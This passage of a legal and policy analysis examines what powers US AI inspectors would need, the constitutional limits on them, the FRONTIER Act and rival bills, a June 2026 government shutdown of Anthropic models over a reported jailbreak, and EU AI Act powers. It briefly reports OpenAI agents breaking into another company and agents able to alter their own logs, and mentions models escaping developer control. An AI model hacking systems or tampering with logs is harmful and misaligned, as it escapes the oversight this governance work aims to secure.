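The FRONTIER Act would not clearly fix this. It requires the developer to report an incident to the government within 72 hours of learning of it, so a tester who took a week to tell the developer would delay the report by a week. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for IVO assessments. These could include a check of the network before each test, written limits on what an agent may access, and a deadline for telling both the developer and the government when something goes wrong. Those rules would cover only licensed IVOs, so Congress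 would need a separate provision for testers who work for the government or by private agreement, as both of these did.

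## What powers would inspectors need, and what limits does the Constitution set?

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI see only what those companies agree to show them. An inspector would need legal powers that still apply when a company objects. American officials already have each of the main powers over at least one other industry.

| Power | Existing American example | Likely objection from an AI developer |
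|---|---|---|
| Know whom to inspect | Drug makers register their factories with the FDA every year | The form reveals sensitive business information |
| Enter | NRC inspectors have immediate access to reactors | A search without a warrant |
| Demand records and weights | The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents in an investigation | Too broad; takes trade secrets; compels speech |
| Question staff | Examiners of national banks can question officers under oath | Legal privilege; self-incrimination |
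| Order corrections | Workplace safety officials set deadlines for fixing hazards | A vague standard, and no chance to contest it first |
| Stop operations | The Interior Department can halt a surface mine that poses an imminent danger | No fair hearing |

Congress could probably grant inspectors all six powers over AI developers. The Constitution mainly affects how Congress would have to write those powers, especially how soon a company that objects could go before a judge.

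### Registration

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, including who held the model's weights and how they protected the weights. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industries that matter to national defence, and critics doubted that the act authorized the requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A statute requiring these reports would remove the doubt, and a later president could not revoke it.

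Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, because the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. The statement must list the company's names, offices and contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. It doesn't have to list the company's models or where it trains them, so an inspector with only the register could contact the company but wouldn't know which models or sites to inspect. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for most other violations.

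A developer would have little chance of overturning a basic registration requirement in court, since many kinds of businesses already have to register. Requiring developers to list their models and training sites would raise stronger objections on security grounds, which Congress could address by keeping the list confidential.

### Entering the premises

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and a search usually requires a warrant from a judge. The Supreme Court applied this rule to business inspections in *See v. Seattle* (1967). See had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a routine survey of the city, and Seattle convicted him for it. The Court reversed the conviction because the inspector had no warrant. In a companion case about homes, the Court made such warrants fairly easy to get. Officials need to show only that a building falls within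 a reasonable programme of inspections, not that it is probably unsafe.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho could require a workplace safety inspector to get a warrant. The law had let inspectors enter almost any workplace in the country without one. The Court noted that inspectors could still make surprise visits, because they could get a warrant without telling the company in advance. It also recognized an exception for "closely regulated" industries such as liquor and firearms, whose owners know when they enter the business that they will be inspected.

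In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the exception to a Wisconsin quarry. Federal law required inspectors to check every surface mine against published safety standards at least twice a year, and every underground mine at least four times. The Court held that this regular programme protected owners about as well as a warrant would. If an owner refused entry, inspectors couldn't force their way in. The government had to ask a court for an order, and the owner could object there.

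The Court turned the exception into a three-part test in *New York v. Burger* (1987), when it upheld a New York law under which police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen cars. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

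*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception for closely regulated industries harder to use. The city required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck the rule down, five to four, because hoteliers could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The majority rejected the city's argument that hotels were closely regulated. It said that the Court had recognized only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards) and that running a hotel posed no comparable danger to the public. Lower courts have accepted several others, including trucking.

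### Are AI developers closely regulated?

Frontier AI developers don't currently fall under the warrant exception for closely regulated industries, because no federal statute regulates the safety of frontier models. A new statute could change that. In *Dewey* the Court said an industry doesn't need a long history of regulation to qualify, because otherwise nuclear power could never have qualified when it was new. But Congress can't bring an industry under the exception just by declaring that it qualifies. After *Patel*, the government would also have to show that developing frontier models is dangerous in itself.

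The government would have good evidence that AI development can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, and OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for hacking ability. A developer would answer that people mostly use its models to write emails and software, which is no more dangerous than running a hotel. A court would be unlikely to accept that answer from a company training the most capable hacking systems, but it might accept it from a smaller company that had only crossed a compute threshold.

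Congress could let inspectors apply for warrants, so that their access wouldn't depend on whether AI falls under the warrant exception for closely regulated industries. If Congress also wanted to qualify for that exception, the statute would name the companies it covers, the places and records inspectors may examine, and the purpose of each visit. It would also set a schedule, or a neutral method of choosing whom to visit, so that an official couldn't single out a company the White House disliked. If a developer refused entry, inspectors would go to a judge instead of entering by force. In *Patel*, the Court suggested that police could guard a hotel's register while a judge considered the hotel's objection. The equivalent for AI would be an order to preserve logs and weights, since people or agents can alter a log in seconds.

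Resident inspectors are harder to fit within this law because they couldn't get a new warrant for each day on site. Reactor operators accept them as a condition of their licence. Without a licence for AI, Congress could ask developers to consent to resident inspectors in exchange for a benefit, such as protection from overlapping state audits.

Using private assessors doesn't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require developers to open their records and systems to licensed assessors (IVOs), with penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing. The attorney general would have to sue to collect, so a judge would eventually hear the developer's objection, but the daily penalties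 could build up in the meantime. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because its daily fines have a minimum instead of a maximum and it provides no way to contest a demand first. Congress could fix either bill by adding a clause that suspends penalties while a judge considers a prompt, good-faith objection.

### Records and staff

Agencies can demand documents more easily than they can enter a building. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a demand is generally lawful if the agency has authority over the subject and the demand is reasonably specific and seeks relevant information. Nearly all demands for test results, security logs and minutes of release decisions would meet that standard. The company can ask a court to narrow a demand.

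Logs of customers' conversations raise a harder legal question because customers have privacy interests as well as the company. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search when they made Google hand over data on phones near a crime scene, Lau and colleagues report. The case concerned location data and a criminal investigation, so it doesn't settle what safety inspectors may read. A careful statute would still give inspectors conversations with the names removed and require a warrant to identify anyone.

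Staff can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but a company has no such right. Developers would be more likely to invoke attorney–client privilege, particularly for messages about an incident that might lead to lawsuits. Banking law offers a partial solution by letting a bank give privileged papers to its examiners without losing the privilege against anyone else, so the bank has less reason to withhold them.

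Workplace safety inspectors can question employees in private. The FRONTIER Act gives assessors access to a developer's personnel but doesn't require interviews to be private. Its July text also has no clause against retaliation, although anyone, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident to the government in confidence. After the dismissals at OpenAI in October, employees might want more protection before speaking freely.

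### Trade secrets and copied weights

A developer's weights and training methods are among its most valuable trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes one. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, the law required the agency to keep data confidential if the company marked it as a trade secret. The Court said that publishing data submitted under that rule, or using it to assess a rival's product, could be a taking. It found no taking for data Monsanto submitted after the law changed in 1978, because the company knew the new terms.

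Under that reasoning, inspectors could examine secrets as long as they kept the promises in the statute. The FRONTIER Act exempts assessors' reports and supporting materials from public records requests. A later Congress might therefore have to pay for the secrets in old reports if it published them. The exemption covers only material from these assessments, so incident reports would depend on the general exemption for confidential business information.

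The Constitution might limit the terms Congress can set. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that selling an ordinary product, in this case raisins, is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. It treated Monsanto's pesticides differently because they were dangerous. Developers and the government would therefore disagree over whether AI models are more like raisins or pesticides.

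Compensating a developer wouldn't undo the theft of its model's weights from the government. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency. Within weeks of one release, attackers had used one of its tools in WannaCry, malicious software that spread worldwide and disrupted British hospitals. A government copy of a frontier model's weights would be a similar target. If the developer and the government each had an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, the copy would raise the total risk from 2% to about 4%.

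S. 2938 lets the Energy Department ask for model weights but sets no rules for protecting them. The department runs laboratories that guard nuclear weapons secrets, so it is a better choice than most agencies. Congress could still make inspection on the developer's machines the normal method and let officials copy the weights only when they explain in writing why inspection there would not work. This would reduce the risk of theft and the developer's claim for compensation, but inspectors would have to rely on equipment the developer controls.

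### Disclosure as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts review requirements to disclose facts in commerce fairly leniently. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to state in his advertisement what clients might have to pay, because the information was factual and uncontroversial.

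California has had more trouble with laws that require companies to give opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. That year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court also blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The state would have kept those assessments confidential, so confidentiality alone doesn't keep a law from being blocked.

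A developer could argue that a requirement to publish a safety framework also forces it to give opinions on a controversial subject. This argument is weak against a duty to report the theft of model weights, which is a factual matter, but stronger against a duty to state how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The government's best reply is that frontier safety laws concern weapons, hacking and loss of control, whereas the California laws concerned which lawful speech people might see. Congress could make such a law easier to defend in court by asking developers to report test results, incidents and security measures, and leaving the opinions to the assessors.

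The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes no provision ending its ban on similar state laws if a court strikes down its disclosure duties. The court would have to guess what Congress wanted, and the country could end up with neither the federal duties nor the state ones.

### Ordering corrections

Workplace safety officials can give an employer a deadline for fixing a hazard. An employer who contests the order in good faith usually doesn't have to comply until the case ends. This protects the employer, but an AI developer could replace a faulty model several times before the case was over. Congress could require urgent corrections to start at once, with a quick hearing afterwards, and keep the slower procedure for less urgent problems such as incomplete records.

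Specific orders would survive a court challenge more easily than general ones. A judge can check compliance with an order to "store agents' logs where the agents can't edit them," but the parties could dispute what "reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level" means.

The Constitution may also limit how an agency imposes fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through its in-house judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The ruling may not cover every safety violation, but the FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem by having the attorney general go to court to collect penalties.

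### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, imposing the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred even the company's foreign employees from using the models and gave no details of the national security concern.

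The government did not publish its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act's regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement, without the usual public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but, according to Rozenshtein, had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

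Rozenshtein thinks the department plausibly had the authority, depending on what it meant to control. Weights are the clearest case, because they are technology in the ordinary sense. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might have fixed the flaw. The department could also argue that some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. It is much less clear that using a model over the internet is an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

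The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and repair it, that this had exposed a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If Sacks was right, there was a strong case for acting within hours, but neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

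Critics objected mainly to the method. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" available, and noted that the White House had chosen voluntary review only ten days earlier. That description has a legal basis, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary law on judicial review. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on chips for China. A writer at the Cato Institute linked the shutdown, which came without a public explanation, to wider concerns about free speech.

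The order also affected people outside the dispute. Legion LegalTech, the firm that sued, said the order threatened the company's existence because its developers were in Canada. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argued that the shutdown angered Europeans and hurt the people who defend computer networks.

White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The Commerce Department settled for less when it lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had blocked the specific jailbreak and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, so it could use the same power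 again. Courts may never decide whether the order was lawful, because judges usually dismiss a case once the disputed restriction has ended.

### Designing a power to stop a model

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in a statute. Current proposals differ on who would decide and what they would have to prove.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | June export controls |
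|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nobody; the ban is automatic | Commerce secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce Department |
| Ground | Developer hasn't joined the testing programme or supplied materials | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | National security concern, without published details |
| Covers internal use | No | Yes | Yes | Only by foreign staff |
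| Time limit | Until the developer complies | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Not reported | None; lasted 18 days |
| When a judge is involved | No special procedure | After a final order | Before the halt | Only if someone sues, with limited review |

The ban in S. 2938 is the easiest to enforce, because officials only have to show that a developer didn't cooperate, but it can't stop a developer that does. A related proposal would require CAISI to test models before release but would let developers proceed if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models limits how effective such a requirement can be.

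Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days. Together, the provisional order and the first final order could keep a model offline for up to 135 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

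These orders would be hard to evade because they would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill's standard of "imminent catastrophic risk" is looser than it sounds. The bill defines the term as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, the standard covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is far off.

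The bill's weakest point is that it delays judicial review. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never review it. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without a judge considering the evidence. Anthropic could have asked for the order to be withdrawn and received an answer within 14 days, but the secretary who issued the order would have decided the request.

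The Constitution allows the government to act first in an emergency and hold a hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld immediate orders to stop dangerous mining, partly because an operator could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days, and then go to court. A developer could use that case to argue that review under the FRONTIER Act is too slow. Letting a judge review a provisional order within about a week would answer that argument without delaying the order.

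Anthropic's draft would require officials to go to a judge before acting. This could still be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders the same day, without hearing the other side if necessary. But officials would need evidence ready to show the judge, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on the scale the draft requires. However, the draft's test is the risk of harm, so a judge could act before any harm occurred.

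Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft try to prevent another shutdown like the one in June. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid that clause by giving a different reason, such as an ordinary national security concern. The developer could then sue, but it would have to prove to a judge that catastrophic risk was the real reason.

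### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act already provides powers to inspect AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

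A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. Fines under the FRONTIER Act, at its maximum of $1 million a day, would take 600 days to reach that amount. The strictest European duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Those duties would therefore cover the 9×10^25 model in the earlier example, which falls just short of the American bills' threshold.

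The European powers have gaps too. None of the three articles gives officials a right to enter a developer's offices, and a model that a developer uses only internally may fall outside them. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these articles in their first four months. That is weak evidence about whether the powers work, because the Commission need not announce its requests for documents and outsiders can't tell how often it has made them.

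### The President's control

Congress could once have given these powers to a commission whose members the president couldn't easily dismiss. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has almost eliminated that option. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for him, six to three. The majority reasoned that the commission makes binding rules and investigates and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove officials with such powers. It overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners.

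The same reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI commission that wrote and enforced rules. The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different because of its historical roots in the early national banks, but a new AI inspectorate would have no comparable history. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep a Federal Reserve governor in office while her case continues, according to Ballotpedia.

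Inspectors below the top level might also be exposed to dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's broad language might give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees, but that other precedents still protect them. If those protections weakened, an inspector could lose his job for reporting a fault at a favoured company.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary appoints the Under Secretary and makes the final decision on emergency orders. The bill doesn't protect its officials from dismissal. It relies on written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and eventual court review. These safeguards would make it harder to punish a company without evidence, but would do little about a secretary who ignores a real danger.

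Congress has two ways to reduce that second risk. One is to create a board that only investigates incidents and publishes its findings. Such a board might keep its independence, because the Court acknowledged that some offices exercise no executive power and cited an older case that allowed Congress to give investigative and informative work to officials outside the president's control. The board's independence would be harder to defend if it could also enter a company without consent or impose fines.

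The other way is to let states enforce the federal law. Under the July text, state attorneys general who opt in could sue a developer that refused to give its assessor access, even if the administration did nothing. But if the federal attorney general then brought a case over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, and a lenient federal settlement might end it.
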